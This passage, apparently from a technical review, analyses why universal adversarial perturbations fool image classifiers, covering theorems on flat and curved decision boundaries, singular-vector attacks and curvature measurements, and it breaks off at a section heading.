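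The term "low-rank" can cause a similar confusion. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, but its singular values come from a single perturbation laid out as a grid of pixels. They measure how simple each pattern is, not whether different perturbations lie in a small subspace. Simple patterns can be perpendicular to one another, as vertical stripes of different widths can be.

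### Random noise as a baseline

The 2016 analysis compares the network's normals, and vectors from their subspace, with noise that favours no direction. This is a weak baseline because the noise lacks the structure of images and convolutional networks, so a vector might outperform it just by being smooth.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used a single Fourier wave, a regular pattern of stripes, as a universal perturbation. They chose its frequency by testing many waves on small batches of images, without computing any normals. Under an l-infinity limit of 10, the wave fooled four ImageNet networks on 35% to 50% of images, while random noise fooled them on 8% to 12%. Such a wave has an l2 norm of about 2,700, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 38% at norm 2,000, but they are close enough that it is unclear how much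 of the 38% comes from what the network learned. Fully connected networks mostly lacked this sensitivity in tests on smaller images, which suggests that convolution is part of the cause.

The result is compatible with shared normals. If convolution makes a network sensitive to certain waves, those waves will appear in many of its normals and among the leading singular vectors. The correlation between normals would then have little to do with the particular classes.

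A shared direction can also come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the line between the two class averages. They computed this direction from the images alone, yet the shift cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

A better baseline would use random vectors with the same mix of spatial frequencies as the normals, or the normals of an untrained network. The 2016 paper includes neither. Franceschi and colleagues supply some of the theory for the first option, since they also analysed Gaussian noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, which can be stronger in some directions than others. The component of this noise along a unit normal u has variance uᵀΣu, so noise concentrated in the directions where the normals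 lie will reach the boundary at a smaller norm than noise spread over all directions.

### The gap between 38% and 85%

A random vector from the normal subspace fools fewer than half as many images as the universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that their algorithm searches for an especially effective direction instead of drawing one at random. Choosing the direction plausibly helps. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built fairly effective perturbations from a small number of images by computing the input directions that most disturb a network's hidden layers. However, those directions need not be normal to the decision boundary.

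If the boundary is flat, a random vector from the subspace points away from it as often as towards it, so on average it can move at most half of the images across their nearest boundary. In a rough calculation that assumes every normal lies in the subspace, the component of the random vector along a normal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 and exceeds 50 in about 40% of cases. This is close to the measured 38%, though partly by luck, because real distances to the boundary vary. The same calculation predicts that random vectors from the whole space fool almost no images, but they fool 10%. The calculation still suggests that 38% is about as much as a random vector from this subspace could achieve with a flat boundary.

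To fool 85% of images across flat boundaries, a vector would have to point towards the boundary near most images. The singular values cannot show whether such a direction exists, because they ignore sign. The sum of the minimal perturbations provides a rough test, because normals that point to the same side reinforce each other in the sum and opposite ones cancel. If most normals had a component of just 1/40 along the sum, scaling it to norm 2,000 would move those images a distance of 50 towards the boundary, enough to fool most of them. In the 2016 comparison, the sum did much worse than the universal perturbation. The test is imperfect, because the sum gives extra weight to images far from the boundary and some other direction might suit more of the normals. Even so, the result is evidence that agreement in sign does not explain the gap.

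A more direct check would be to measure how much of the universal perturbation lies in the subspace of boundary normals, but the 2016 paper does not report this.

The 2017 analysis also tested random vectors from the normal subspace on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. There, too, they fooled the network on fewer images than the original algorithm's perturbation did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that correlated normals only partly explain universal perturbations in deep networks, although they also proved that such normals guarantee a short universal perturbation when the boundary is locally flat. Later work extended the singular-value measurement to audio classifiers and adversarially trained networks.

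## What follows if the boundary is locally flat

If the boundary near each input is flat, its normal vector there describes it almost completely. The theorem in the 2017 analysis shows how short a universal perturbation can be when these normals lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. This is a first-order explanation, meaning that it treats the network as linear near each input. Explanations of this kind predate the discovery of universal perturbations.

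### The linearity hypothesis

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave almost linearly. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. If a linear score w·x in d dimensions has weights that all have magnitude a, changing every entry of x by ε, with the sign of the matching weight, raises the score by εad. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by only about εa√d. The first change is √d times as large as the second, or about 390 times for an ImageNet input.

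For a deep network, they replaced w with the gradient of the training loss at the image and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it gave an error rate of 99.9% on a classifier with linear scores and 89.4% on a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units. They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for their hypothesis.

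The method computes a new vector for each image, but for a linear model with two classes all these vectors are the same up to sign. The paper includes an example of this, a logistic regression that classifies 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding one fixed pattern to the digits of one class and subtracting it from the other raised the error rate to 99%. This pattern is a universal direction, although that term was not introduced until two years later.

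The hypothesis does not predict universal directions in deep networks, because a network can be nearly linear around every image and still have a different slope around each. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that, with many classes, one perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weight vector.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis with an algorithm that divides a line through input space into the exact segments on which a piecewise linear network is linear. They rejected its core assumption on several networks, which were less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This counts against the claim about scores more than the claim that the boundary is flat. For example, if the difference between two scores is an S-shaped function of w·x, it is far from linear along w, but the boundary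 is still a hyperplane.

### The theorem for correlated normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure all lengths in units of the distance to the boundary, so that ‖r(x)‖ = 1 for every input. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- **Correlated normals.** There is a subspace S of m dimensions such that, for almost every input x, the part of r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. If ξ = 0, every normal lies entirely in S. (The 2016 paper uses the same letter for the norm limit, which is unrelated.)
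- **Local flatness.** For almost every x, and every vector v of norm at most ρ with |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, either v or −v changes the label of x.

The radius ρ in the second assumption is

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

where e is 2.718… and δ is the share of inputs that the vector may fail on. The theorem then guarantees a vector v of norm at most ρ such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of all inputs. It is a universal direction, not a universal perturbation.

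The flatness assumption is weaker than its name suggests, because it also holds when the boundary bends towards x. The condition r(x)·v ≥ 1 means that the step goes past the plane tangent to the boundary at the point nearest x, and the assumption is that the label is different where the step ends. This excludes a boundary that bends away from x, or a region beyond the boundary where the original label reappears within distance ρ.

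### How the proof works

The proof draws v at random from the vectors of norm ρ in S and shows that the average draw succeeds on enough inputs.

Each draw of v fools some share of the inputs. The average share over all draws equals the probability that a random v fools an input, averaged over all inputs, because both are averages over the same pairs of vector and input. So it is enough to show that a random v fools each input with probability at least 1 − δ.

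By the flatness assumption, v succeeds on x if |r(x)·v| ≥ 1. Since v lies in S, the part of r(x) outside S contributes nothing to this product, and the part inside has length at least 1 − ξ. Let n be the unit vector along the inside part and u the unit vector along v. Then |r(x)·v| is at least ρ(1 − ξ)|n·u|, so v succeeds whenever

|n·u| ≥ 1 / (ρ(1 − ξ)) = δ / √(em).

Since u is equally likely to point in any direction in S, n·u behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in m dimensions, and such a coordinate typically has size 1/√m. By a standard lemma, it is smaller than δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. A random v therefore fools each input with probability at least 1 − δ, so the share of inputs fooled, averaged over v, is also at least 1 − δ. Some v must fool at least that share, which completes the proof.

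The argument treats each input separately, so the correlation between inputs matters only through m, which has an effect because a random vector has larger components in a space with fewer dimensions. The argument covers typical draws as well as the best one. If the average failure rate is at most δ, at least half of all draws fail on at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs. This is the theoretical basis for the 2016 test with a random vector from the normal subspace.

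### The bound in numbers

For m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is √271.8/0.2, or about 82, so a vector 82 times as long as the minimal perturbation is enough to fool 80% of inputs with one sign or the other. For comparison, √d is about 390 for ImageNet, and the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 were about 39 times as long as the minimal perturbation.

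The comparison with √d understates how much the subspace helps, because √d is only the order of magnitude for a random vector. Setting m = d in the theorem's formula gives about 3,200, so restricting the normals to 100 dimensions shortens the guaranteed vector by a factor of √(d/100), or about 39.

The lemma in the proof is also loose by about a factor of two. In 100 dimensions, a coordinate of a random unit vector approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its absolute value exceeds 0.0253 in 80% of cases. A norm of about 39.5 is therefore enough to reach 80%, and this is almost exactly the length of the vectors found. But the 80% counts both signs of the perturbation, and a single sign fools only half as many, the same 40% as calculated earlier for CaffeNet's normal subspace. The close match in length also depends on m = 100, the number of singular vectors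 the experimenters chose to keep, which is not an estimate of how many dimensions the normals occupy.

The bound on the norm grows quickly if the assumptions are relaxed or the target is raised. Fooling 95% of inputs instead of 80% raises it to 330. If the normals have only half their length in S, it doubles. Real normals also do not meet a single threshold for almost every input. If the subspace holds 90% of their squared length, a bound that Dohmatob and colleagues proved implies that at least 87% of the normals have a component of 0.5 or more in it. Applying the theorem's argument to those inputs alone guarantees a fooling rate of about 69% (again with either sign) at a norm of 165.

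The flatness assumption is harder to satisfy when the perturbation is 82 times the minimal length. On ImageNet, such a perturbation has a norm of about 4,100, twice the limit in the 2016 experiments. The theorem assumes that, within that distance, no point beyond the tangent plane has the original label.

### Linear classifiers with many classes

A linear classifier with L classes satisfies both assumptions exactly. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces, so continuing past the nearest boundary plane never leads back to the original class. The normals to the classifier's boundaries span at most L − 1 dimensions, so the theorem applies with m = L − 1 and ξ = 0, and the guaranteed norm is proportional to √(L − 1).

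For ten classes and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 25. For 1,000 classes it is about 261, well above the 39 found in deep networks. The normals of deep networks typically span even more dimensions, which makes the bound larger. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the flat model only a partial explanation.

The reason is weaker than it looks, because a large upper bound does not rule out a short universal perturbation. Suppose the L weight vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and each input's score for its own class exceeds its score for every other class by g. The distance to the nearest boundary is then g/√2. Adding a positive multiple of w_k raises only the score of class k, so a multiple just longer than g moves the input into class k. The same vector works for inputs of every class except k, so with 1,000 equally common classes it fools 99.9% of inputs.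 It is only about 1.4 times as long as the minimal perturbation, although the theorem's bound is 261.

For a real input, the predicted class's score does not exceed every other class's score by the same amount, and the boundary with an arbitrary class k is usually much further away than the nearest boundary. Still, the example shows that with more than two classes, a single vector can change the predictions for more than half the inputs even if the boundaries are flat. The vector only has to align more with one class's weights than with the others'. It also produces a dominant class, because in any linear classifier a long enough step along v sends every input to the class with the largest w_k·v. Evidence against the flat model therefore has to come from measurements of real boundaries rather than from the size of the bound.

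### Margins and alignment

The 2017 theorem depends on the nearest boundary point, which is hard to find exactly in a deep network. Dohmatob and colleagues built a theory from quantities that can be computed at the input itself, given access to the network. They consider two classes and a single score f, positive for one class and negative for the other, and ask how many positive-class inputs a step can move across the boundary. The margin of an input is its score divided by the length of its gradient, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. If f were linear, this would be the distance to the boundary. The alignment of a subspace V with an input is the length of the unit gradient's projection onto V.

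For a linear score, a step of length ε within V can lower f by at most ε times the length of the gradient's projection onto V. An input with alignment α can therefore be moved to the boundary if its margin is at most αε. For example, if the boundary passes through the origin, inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, and V is a random 100-dimensional subspace, the alignment is about 0.1. A step of length 10, compared with a typical input norm of 100, is then enough for every input within distance 1 of the boundary, which is about 68% of the class. The same vector works for all these inputs because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere.

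For a curved score the theory limits how fast the gradient can change. Let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto V, and let the gradient change by at most K per unit of distance. After a step of length s in the best direction within V, the score is at most

f(x) − ps + Ks²/2.

If f(x) is no more than p²/(2K), this expression reaches zero by s = 2f(x)/p, which is twice the margin divided by the alignment. Allowing for curvature therefore doubles the bound on the distance to the boundary along V. The fooling rate of V at norm ε is at least the share of inputs with a margin of αε/2 or less, minus the share with an alignment below α and the share with a very small gradient. The guarantee holds only up to a maximum ε, since the gradient may reverse direction further out. A second version assumes that the gradient is nearly constant within some radius, and it increases the distance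 bound by less than a factor of two.

Applied to a single direction, the theory explains why the top singular vector of the gradients can be a good attack. Suppose this vector accounts for 80% of the gradients' squared length. Then at least 73% of the gradients have a component of 0.5 or more along it. If 90% of the inputs have margins below some length t and the score is locally linear, a step of length 2t along this vector fools at least 63% of the class. This argument requires one dominant direction, but the singular values of the ImageNet networks have a long tail. The bound for those networks is therefore useful only for subspaces of many dimensions, in which each input may need its own vector.

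The theorem doesn't match the experiment described for it. The proof uses the average of ηηᵀ, where η is the unit gradient, but the formula in the experimental section first subtracts the mean gradient. For a linear classifier, this would remove the direction that all inputs share and leave a matrix of zeros.

Dohmatob and colleagues measured fooling rates on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. The rates stayed above the lower bounds they had computed by treating the gradient as exactly constant. Their proofs for neural networks cover only networks with random weights in all but the last layer, and two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. The proofs do not cover fully trained networks or more than two classes.

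### Bounded regions

The 2022 preprint of the same paper contains a different kind of theorem. The 2023 conference version omits it but still mentions the result in its conclusion. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the region of one class is compact (closed and bounded) and that its inputs are spread uniformly over it. They prove that adding a single vector, about √d times shorter than a typical input, moves almost all of these inputs out of the region.

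The proof starts with a ball of radius 1. Shifting the ball by a vector of length ε leaves an overlap that fits in a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), and in d dimensions volume scales with the d-th power of the radius. The share of inputs that stay inside is therefore at most e^(−dε²/8). For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, at least 95% of the inputs leave the ball. For other shapes, the proof uses a classical inequality showing that, among all regions of equal volume, a ball overlaps most with its shifted copies. The same guarantee then holds for a vector twice as long, with length measured relative to the radius of the ball of equal volume.

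This result does not explain the image experiments. It holds for random directions, whereas random vectors of the size of a universal perturbation change only about 10% of ImageNet labels. The discrepancy comes from the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed. In a high-dimensional ball, almost all of the volume lies near the surface, so a typical input is only about 1/d away from the boundary. Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to change a label, and a vector of length 1/√d is already that long. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the uniform distribution could be replaced by a density that stays above some positive level throughout the region. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy even that condition, because they fill so little of the space of possible images.

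### Singular vectors of hidden layers

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets applied the first-order approximation to a hidden layer instead of the boundary. Let h(x) be the output of the layer and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. A small perturbation v changes the layer's output by approximately J(x)v. They looked for the v that maximises

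Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q

over a batch of images x, subject to a fixed l-infinity norm. The q-norm adds up the q-th powers of the changes, so a large q gives most weight to the outputs that change most. If the layer has a single output and the batch a single image, the solution is the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method.

Stacking the Jacobians of all images in the batch gives one matrix A, and the solution is a generalised singular vector of A. Each iteration of the power method used to compute it multiplies v by A, raises the absolute value of every entry to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, multiplies by Aᵀ, and keeps only the sign of each entry. The final vector therefore changes every pixel by the full permitted amount. With l2 norms and q = 2, the procedure reduces to repeated multiplication by AᵀA, which stretches the component along the top singular vector more than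 any other. Storing A would take about 30 terabytes for one layer and 64 images, but automatic differentiation can compute the products with A and Aᵀ without storing the matrix.

Under the usual l-infinity limit of 10, singular vectors computed from 64 images fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. The 2016 algorithm fooled the two VGG networks on about 78%, but it used 10,000 images. The singular vectors do much better with few images. On VGG-19, they reached 56% with 16 images, whereas the 2016 algorithm reached about 20% with 128.

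The best vectors came from early layers and transferred well to other networks. The vector for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, in both cases more than the vector built for that network did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the vectors disrupt edge detection, which different networks learn in similar ways.

Early layers may also explain why normals are correlated. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score difference with respect to the image is J(x)ᵀg, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the hidden layer and g is the gradient of the score difference with respect to that layer. If J(x) amplifies the same few image directions for every photograph, those directions will be prominent in most normals, whichever classes meet at the boundary. This is plausible because a layer applies the same filters to every photograph. But the size of the amplification is a poor guide to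 the fooling rate. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times as large as another's but a slightly lower fooling rate.

The method is less effective on newer networks. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran it on nine of them, using 256 images and searching for the best layer and q. The fooling rates ranged from 13% for an EfficientNet to 50% for ResNet101, with 26% and 31% for two vision transformers. Small values of q worked best for most networks, whereas the 2017 paper got its best results on VGG-19 near q = 5. Kuvshinova and colleagues reached much higher rates, up to 95%, when they changed only 5% of the pixels but let each change be as large as the full brightness range. For changes that large, a linear approximation around the original image is no longer reliable.

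The objective has the same value for v and −v, so it does not depend on which side of an image the boundary lies. If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, at most one of v and −v could fool it, and their fooling rates would average at most 50%. The rate on VGG-19 is 60%, so either the power method happened to return the better sign, or some images are within reach of a boundary in both directions. The latter requires several flat boundaries around an image or one that curves towards the image.

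## Shared directions in which the boundary curves

In the second half of their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied boundaries that curve towards the image, which v and −v can both cross. They proved that a short universal perturbation exists if the boundaries near most images curve this way along the same directions, and then looked for such directions in trained networks.

### Normal curvature and the enclosing disc

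Let z = x + r(x) be the boundary point nearest to x, and let v be a unit vector tangent to the boundary there. The plane that contains v and the normal at z cuts the boundary in a curve, whose curvature at z is the boundary's normal curvature along v, κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖. As before, F is the rival class's score minus the current one, and H is its Hessian. The formula follows from a second-order approximation, in which moving from z a distance t along v, and then a distance s along the normal towards x's side, changes F by t²(vᵀHv)/2 − s‖∇F‖. This change is zero on the boundary, so s = κt²/2. With κ = 0.02, the boundary ten units along v is one unit off the tangent plane, on x's side.

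In a d-dimensional input space, the boundary has d − 1 perpendicular tangent directions at z, called principal directions. The curvatures in these directions, called principal curvatures, completely describe how the boundary bends there. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes the boundary near z as a paraboloid whose shape depends on these curvatures.

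The theorem needs a condition on more than the immediate neighbourhood of z. Let x be at distance 1 from the boundary. In the plane of r(x) and v, draw a disc of radius R on x's side that touches the tangent line at z. Suppose every point in this plane with x's label lies inside the disc. Then any step from x in this plane that leaves the disc changes the label. A step at right angles to r(x) leaves the disc after a distance of √(2R − 1), and even a step directly away from z leaves it after 2R − 1.

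### The theorem for curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again measure lengths in units of the distance to the boundary, so r = r(x) has length 1. They model the boundary as a quadratic surface and assume that, for almost every x, a vector v of norm at most ρ changes the label if

(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) / ‖∇F‖ + r·(v − r) ≥ 0.

They also assume that there is an m-dimensional subspace S of shared curved directions. For almost every x, a random direction v in S must satisfy the following condition with probability at least 1 − β: uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖ is at least κ for every unit vector u in the plane of r and v. The theorem then guarantees a single vector of norm at most

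ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of all inputs. It is a universal perturbation, whereas the theorem for flat boundaries guarantees only a universal direction. The normals can point anywhere.

Two details of the published statement need correcting. The definition of the quadratic model uses ≤, but the proof uses ≥, as does the condition above. The flat case confirms that ≥ is correct, because with H = 0 the condition becomes r·v ≥ 1, which means the step goes past the tangent plane. The quadratic term also lacks the usual factor of ½, so the formula implies a disc of radius 1/(2κ), although the paper gives the radius as 1/κ.

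### How the proof works

As with flat boundaries, it is enough to show that a random vector of norm ρ from S changes the label of each x with probability at least 1 − δ − β.

Write the vector as ρu, where u has length 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the curvature condition holds in the plane of r and u, so the quadratic term is at least κ‖ρu − r‖². The label then changes if κ‖ρu − r‖² + r·(ρu − r) ≥ 0. Since r and u both have length 1, this expands to

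κρ² + κ − 1 + ρ(1 − 2κ)(r·u) ≥ 0.

The only random quantity is r·u, which is negative when u tilts away from the nearest boundary point. In m dimensions a random direction seldom tilts far. The probability that r·u is below −C/√m is at most δ, where C = √(2 ln(2/δ)). The factor 1 − 2κ lies between 0 and 1, because a κ above ½ would make the disc too small to hold the ball of radius 1 around x, all of which has x's label. It is therefore enough that

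κρ² ≥ 1 + Cρ/√m.

Solving this quadratic inequality and rounding up gives the ρ in the theorem.

Each term of ρ corresponds to a distance in the disc. A sideways step to the edge has length about √(2R), which equals 1/√κ for R = 1/(2κ). The term C/(κ√m) is the extra length needed if the step tilts away from z. It shrinks as m grows, because random directions in a larger space tilt less. The flat theorem depends on m in the opposite way, because there a vector succeeds only by having a large component along the normal.

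### The bound in numbers

For κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the tilt term is 2.15 and the sideways term is 3.16, so ρ is about 5.3. The flat theorem gives 82 for the same m and δ. Raising the target from 80% to 95% of inputs (with β = 0) increases the curved bound only to 5.9, while the flat bound grows to 330. If κ is the true curvature, so that the disc has radius 1/κ = 10, including the missing factor of ½ raises the curved bound from 5.3 to about 8.8.

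The value 0.1 is only an illustration. The universal perturbations for ImageNet were about 40 times as long as the minimal perturbation. For the theorem to guarantee that length with the same m and δ, the disc's radius must be at most about 66 times the distance to the boundary. For a step exactly at right angles to r(x), a radius of 800 times that distance is enough. So the boundary can be almost flat on the scale of a minimal perturbation. With the larger radius, it shifts by only 0.0006 of the distance to x over a sideways step as long as the minimal perturbation, but by the whole distance over a step 40 times as long, because the shift grows with the square of the step. This is why methods such as DeepFool can rely on linear approximations to these networks, even though curvature may matter at the length of a universal perturbation.

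However, the theorem requires more than a curved boundary. The plane of r and v includes r, so F must also accelerate along the normal, a direction in which the boundary has no curvature. The experiments take measurements only along tangent directions.

### Random vectors from the curved subspace

To look for shared directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the point on LeNet's decision boundary nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They projected the Hessian at each point onto the tangent plane and averaged the 100 matrices. The leading eigenvectors of the result are the directions in which the boundary's average positive curvature is greatest, and the first m of them span the curved subspace.

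They then measured the boundary near 1,000 validation images. Along random directions in the subspace, the average curvature was strongly positive when m was small, and it fell as they added dimensions. This measurement is the most direct evidence for the second form of the hypothesis, because it keeps the sign of the curvature and uses new images. It does not test the length in the theorem, because the measured values cannot serve as κ without being divided by ‖∇F‖.

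The theorem also predicts that random vectors from the curved subspace should be universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew such vectors and scaled them to a fifth of the norm at which random noise fools LeNet on most images. By the √d rule, this is about 11 times the minimal perturbation. For small m, the vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, and random vectors from the normal subspace did clearly worse. The 2016 algorithm fooled the network at a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

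The 85% is more informative than the same rate for an optimised vector. A random draw is as likely to give −v as v, so if 85% is typical, each must change the label of about 85% of images. At most about 15% of images then keep their label under v, and at most about 15% under −v. At least about 70% therefore change label under both, which cannot happen if the boundary near each image is a single flat surface.

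Several flat boundaries could also allow both v and −v to change an image's label. A CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, and v might cross the boundary with one of them while −v crosses the boundary with another. The comparison with the normal subspace doesn't exclude this, because that subspace contains only the normals to each image's nearest boundary. Recording the new label under v and under −v would help separate the two accounts, since the two labels should usually match if the same curved boundary lies in both directions.

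### Cross-sections and other networks

The evidence on ImageNet is visual. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices of CaffeNet's boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and a universal perturbation v from the 2016 algorithm. The boundary bends strongly towards the image in these slices but is nearly straight in slices along random vectors. They found the same contrast for LeNet on CIFAR-10. They stress that the algorithm finds these curved directions even though it has no curvature term.

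Part of this result follows from the choice of v, though. In the plane of r(x) and v, the boundary passes through z at right angles to r(x). If v changes the label and is nearly perpendicular to r(x), some boundary must cross the line from x to x + v, so the slice will show the region narrowing on that side regardless of why v changes the label. An equal bend on the side of −v would be more informative, because the algorithm was not designed to produce one.

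A second set of slices avoids most of this circularity, because the direction was found without using the network it was tested on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curved subspace from CaffeNet, fixed one direction in it, and sliced the boundary of VGG-16 along that direction. The boundary curved towards the image in most of the examples shown, and again hardly curved along random directions.

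For the smaller networks, they measured the overlap directly by computing the principal angles between the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN (Network in Network, another convolutional design), both trained on CIFAR-10. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first few angles were very small, much smaller than those between random subspaces. The random baseline is necessary because even random subspaces, if they are large, contain vectors separated by fairly small angles. For example, two random 200-dimensional subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 input space have a first principal angle of about 60 degrees, although two random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

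### Diversity, transfer and retraining

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the curved subspace to explain three of the 2016 observations. One network has many universal perturbations because most directions in the subspace work as one. The examples they drew from it had normalised inner products below 0.1, the same bound as for the five GoogLeNet vectors. The perturbations transfer because different networks share part of the subspace. Retraining on a few perturbations achieves little because the network becomes robust to those vectors while the other directions still work.

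The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Sampling directly demonstrates the diversity on LeNet. For transfer, the small principal angles show that two networks share curved directions, but the 2017 analysis does not test whether pairs with more overlap also have higher transfer rates. The angles also do not explain why VGG-16's vector fooled ResNet-152 much more often than ResNet-152's vector fooled VGG-16, since the angle between two subspaces is the same in both directions. The explanation of retraining is untested. It implies that training should suppress the whole subspace, and the first author later proposed a training penalty on curvature.

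The theorem guarantees that labels change, but it does not cover dominant classes because its assumptions don't specify which class lies beyond the boundary.

### Mostly flat, with a negative average

In a companion study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that the boundary bends away from the image on average, which qualifies the claim that it bends towards the image. They computed all principal curvatures near 1,000 validation images for LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, and among the rest, negative curvatures (where the boundary bends away from the image) outweighed positive ones.

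Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also examined the shape of whole regions. They took pairs of inputs to which CaffeNet gives the same label and searched for a path between them along which the label never changes. When a path failed, they moved its midpoint back into the region and repeated the process on each half. The search succeeded for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, including pairs in which one input was random noise perturbed to get the same label as the other. The conference version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), adds that the paths were on average only about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

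The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images with the same label keeps that label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually does not. This agrees with the measurements of negative curvature, because the boundary of a convex region never curves negatively as seen from inside.

A negative average curvature is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns only a few directions. Suppose that 20 of the 3,071 tangent directions have curvature 0.1, 200 have curvature −0.02 and the rest are flat. The curvatures add up to −2, an average of about −0.0007. This is also the expected curvature along a random direction, so random noise meets a boundary that is almost flat and bends slightly away. A vector along any of the 20 positive directions still meets a curvature of 0.1. The average does not show whether those 20 directions are the same for every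 image. The signed measurement on LeNet is the relevant evidence for that.

Some of the asymmetry may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest to x. Positive curvature there cannot exceed 1/‖r(x)‖, but negative curvature has no such limit. The size of this effect depends on how close real boundaries come to the limit, which these studies do not report.

Fawzi and colleagues used this asymmetry to detect adversarial images. An image that a minimal perturbation has pushed across the boundary lies on the other side of the same surface, so the curvature measured from there has the opposite sign. The sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. The paper's table swaps the two signs, but both the text and the algorithm treat the average as negative near original images. On ImageNet, a version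 with an adjustable threshold was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet, which suggests that the negative bias extends to larger networks. Its accuracy fell when the perturbations were two or five times as long, as expected of a method that depends on the boundary's local shape.

### How much curved and normal directions overlap

Fawzi and colleagues also looked for shared curved directions without averaging Hessians. They collected the most curved principal directions for 100 training images in a matrix and computed its leading singular vectors. Near 1,000 new images, LeNet's boundary was several times as curved along the first of these vectors as along random ones. Because this comparison uses absolute values, it shows that images share curved directions but not that the curvature is positive.

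The first singular vectors look like small patches of stripes, similar to the edge detectors in a network's early layers. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the curvature in these directions to training, but they did not test an untrained network for comparison. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* found that boundaries become sharply curved with depth even if the weights are random. Training may still determine which directions are curved.

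The first 200 vectors span a subspace that fills about a fifteenth of the input dimensions. Noise confined to this subspace changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally large noise perpendicular to it. Fawzi and colleagues also projected several kinds of vector onto the subspace and measured what fraction of the length remained:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
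| Minimal adversarial perturbation of an image | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Spatial gradient of an image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random noise matches the geometric prediction, √(200/3,072), or about 0.255. A length of 0.64 gives a squared length of 0.41, so by this measure the subspace holds about 41% of a typical adversarial perturbation, six times its share of random noise. The spatial gradient approximates the effect of shifting an image slightly. Its component in the subspace is nearly the same size as that of noise, though Fawzi and colleagues take its small size as a sign that the network has learned to ignore small shifts. The difference between two images has a clearly smaller component than noise does, which fits the finding that nearly straight paths can stay within a region.

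The adversarial perturbations in the table come from DeepFool and differ from image to image, so the 0.64 does not measure universal perturbations. In their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state that universal perturbations also have most of their energy in the shared curved directions.

The 0.64 also makes it harder to separate the two forms of the hypothesis. A minimal perturbation points along the normal, so the subspace of shared curved directions contains a good part of many normals. A random vector of length t from this subspace typically has a component of 0.64t/√200, or 0.045t, along an image's normal, compared with 0.018t for noise from the whole space. Even if every boundary were flat, vectors from the subspace could therefore be about 2.5 times shorter than random noise and still cross the boundary. Some of the success of curved directions may be a first-order effect,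 and later work found that ranking directions by first-order information orders them the same way as ranking them by curvature.

In the LeNet experiment, vectors from the normal subspace fooled fewer images than vectors from the curved subspace. A first-order effect should benefit vectors from the normal subspace most, so this result suggests that such an effect is only part of the explanation.

### Networks made of flat pieces

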